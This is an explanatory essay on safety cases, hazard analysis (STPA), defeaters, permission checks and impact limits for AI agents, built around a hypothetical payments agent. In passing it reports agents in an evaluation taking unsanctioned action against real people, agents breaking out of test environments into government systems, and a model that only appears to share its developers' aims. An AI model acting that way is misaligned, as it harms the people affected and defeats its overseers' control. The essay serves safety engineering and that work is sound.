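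Tests can cause harm too. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, tightened the security of its tests and investigated the model's behaviour. People can evidently learn from such a failure, but the institute had not chosen the scale of the first one.

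### Confined and open versions of the payments agent

Suppose the vendor offers two versions of its agent. The first can pay only existing suppliers, up to $200 at a time and $10,000 a day, and each payment goes out after a 24-hour delay. It sends emails from fixed templates to addresses already on file. The second has the company's bank login, access to its full mailbox and a command line.

| | Confined agent | Agent with open access |
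|---|---|---|
| Most it can pay out wrongly in a day | $10,000 | Whatever the bank allows |
| Information it can send out | The fields in the templates | Anything in the mailbox or on the computer |
| Chance to reverse a payment | 24 hours | Depends on the bank |
| Main subject of testing | The limits, supplier list and templates | The model's behaviour in any situation |

The confined agent could lose more than $50,000 in payments only after at least six days of uncaught errors. To support that claim, engineers have to test ordinary payment software rather than observe the model for 3 million tasks. The limit works whatever causes the errors, including causes nobody has listed. But it covers only money that leaves the account, so it does not stop the agent from repeatedly refusing to pay a small supplier that then goes bankrupt.

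The automotive method therefore transfers well to the confined agent, whose function is bounded and whose first failures are small. Open access removes both properties and makes it almost impossible to search for the triggering conditions. A longer test cannot restore those properties, because testing itself relies on representative tasks and tolerable failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes a similar view of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It notes that risk-management standards were developed when systems were narrow, and that frontier AI creates new kinds of problems as well as making old ones larger.

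Confining a general agent makes it less useful, because customers buy such agents for tasks that nobody specified in advance. Each new permission makes the agent more useful but weakens the safety argument. A company that adds permissions one at a time can end up granting open access without ever deciding to.

### How people build safety cases for advanced AI

Safety cases entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes six decades of use in sectors such as nuclear power, defence and car making. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in a 2024 paper, *Safety Cases*. They distinguish four kinds of argument: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. They define a catastrophe as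 billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and others, explains how the safety argument has to change as models improve. A developer can argue that a weak model is safe by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue from the model's safeguards or its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance.

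In August 2024, AISI announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those of the time, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. In a 2025 post for the institute, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues recommend that a red team review a safety case for faults before it reaches the decision-maker.

For the payments agent, the claim might be that it causes at most one serious harm per million tasks, and the evidence might be 3 million tasks with no recorded serious harm. The argument would have to explain why those tasks resemble future ones and why staff would have noticed a harm. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. Open questions include how to state the main claim and how far test results generalise.

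In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers do not provide a safety case for the model itself to companies that build products on it. The vendor of the payments agent would have to write its own safety case for the agent, even though it can assess the model's risks only from outside.

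### Hazard analysis and the development process

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the term but leaves out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas work on frontier AI concentrates on the decision to deploy. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development rather than because test planes did not crash.

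They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Giving a system the wrong goal is a well-established hazard, but a definition based on billions of dollars in damage makes it unclear whether the same mistake counts when it does less harm. Under such a definition, the payments agent could bankrupt several suppliers without doing anything the safety case covers.

Some arguments also skip steps. In one published case, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on test results, with no explanation of why they establish it. Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation matter only for weak systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable, and Uber ATG's lack of a safety department is a good reason to agree with them.

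Other work answers part of this criticism. Buhl and colleagues describe a team that updates its safety case throughout development, and OpenAI's guidelines apply to training as well as release. Developers can also choose a narrow set of hazards deliberately. Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers who have already identified especially severe hazards should put those first rather than aim for full coverage.

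Feakins and colleagues give their own example, with arguments about development, deployment and later monitoring. It covers two hazardous events that were already prominent in the field: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. The example shows how to organise evidence about known hazards, but not that the older method would find new ones.

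### Objections to safety cases as such

Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*. Researchers who have to write a safety case start looking for reasons the model is safe. Greenblatt expects this bias to be worse at AI companies, which would probably go ahead without a good case and would want the document to make them look good. Greenblatt prefers a risk report, reviewed by independent experts, that collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents and broken commitments.

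The main counterargument is that companies should bear the burden of proof because they control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. If critics had to demonstrate risk instead, missing evidence would count in favour of release rather than against it. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with companies, but expects them to produce bad safety cases and doubts that a bad case would stop them. Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

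Feakins and colleagues recognise this worry as "paper safety", their field's term for documents that merely approve a decision without scrutinising it. They propose collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That would improve an honest company's safety case but do little to reduce a company's incentive to present itself well.

A risk report can omit hazards too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, finds risks missing from the report's 104 pages and proposes adding a section called "Risks Not Considered". Such a section would make the company explain why it left out hazards that other developers had listed, but it could not include a hazard that nobody had thought of.

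### STPA for AI systems

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the most developed answer to the complaint about hazard analysis, and car engineers already use it to find triggering conditions. Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. The analysis covers commands from people and teams as well as from software.

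This produced human, organisational and technical causes that the sketch had not spelled out. In one, staff detect a problem, but commercial pressure leads them to delay shutting the agent down. No component has failed in that scenario, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

In a small demonstration, Mylius followed one of 18 hazards and explored four unsafe commands. Mylius acknowledges that the sketch was not meant to be complete and that other systematic methods might have done as well. The result shows that STPA can add causes to a list, but not how many are still missing. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

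Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked effectively through STPA's checklist of ways a command can go wrong when analysing a system in which language models call other software. But a tool that helps with hazard analysis can make its own mistakes, such as attributing results to the wrong version of a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to such tools and derives 21 principles for the analysis they write and eight for the systems around them.

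### Defeaters and eliminative argument

A defeater can attack a safety case's claim, its evidence, or the inference from one to the other. For the payments agent, a diverted payment of $80,000 would count against the claim. Discovering that staff overlook half of all leaks would weaken the evidence. An update to the model would break the inference from past tasks to future ones.

In an eliminative argument, engineers list such doubts and try to eliminate each one. Confidence grows as they eliminate doubts rather than as they collect favourable results. A simple score is the fraction of listed doubts eliminated, but teams can score higher by listing fewer doubts. A team that eliminates nine of ten doubts scores 90%, while a more imaginative team that eliminates 30 of 40 scores 75%.

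Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many doubts the list is missing. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's doubts, so it may have found about half of all doubts, which would put the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five would be missing. This estimate is probably too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

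The safety case can also include a permanent defeater, "a harm that nobody has listed". Engineers can reduce its importance with evidence that does not depend on the list, such as the daily payment limit or a falling rate of new surprises.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied a defeater-based method to an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the argument.

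### Permissions as a counterpart to the operational design domain

Doshi and colleagues show how a hazard analysis can lead to enforceable permissions, using the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the nature of the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

The analysis starts from what each person values, such as privacy or prompt notice, and works back to the actions that would threaten it. It yields two rules. Event details are private from anyone not attending, and the agent must email each attendee after changing an event. In this design, a separate program checks every action against the rules and can block it, require it, allow it or ask the user for confirmation.

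Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found a case where private data leaked into an email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The test used a model of the tools rather than a working agent, and the guarantee depends on correct privacy labels.

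The privacy rule is useful against unlisted hazards because it makes privacy the default. It protects a job interview or a meeting with a divorce lawyer as well as a medical appointment, without anyone having to list them. An instruction to avoid mentioning medical details would have protected only the medical appointment.

### Impact limits

An impact limit restricts how much an agent changes rather than which harms it causes. The daily payment limit is a simple example. Turner and colleagues proposed a more general one in 2020, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals:

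penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could achieve an additional goal i after taking action a in situation s. Deleting a database would make many other goals harder to achieve, so it would receive a large penalty even if nobody had listed deletion as a harm. The absolute value also penalises gains in ability, which discourages the agent from acquiring access it does not need.

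In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a simulated grid of cells that grow and die. With only one additional, randomly generated goal, the agent avoided many side effects and still completed its task, with modest overhead.

A company's mailbox and bank account are much harder to simulate, so nobody can calculate these values as precisely for the payments agent. The penalty also doesn't count any effect that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged, such as an email that ruins a supplier's reputation. Simple limits on money, messages and deletions are cruder, but engineers can check that they work. These limits have to apply to all copies of the agent together, because if 1,000 customers run the confined version and an update makes every copy fail, the combined loss could reach $10 million a day.

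### Arguments that a system is too weak to cause the harm

If a model cannot perform a step that a harm requires, developers do not have to list every route to that harm. In November 2024, AISI published a template for this kind of inability argument, designed to show that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities.

The argument that an agent is too weak to cause harm holds only while the agent stays that weak. AISI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. It also found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured ability, so a test with a low compute limit can understate what a model can do.

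Inability arguments also work better for catastrophes than for everyday accidents, because designing a dangerous pathogen takes rare skill and paying the wrong supplier or deleting the wrong database does not. A company can make an agent unable to cause such accidents by withholding the access it would need, but must then show that the agent cannot get that access another way. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that agents have broken out of test environments and entered government systems, so the company needs to test its access controls as well as the agent.
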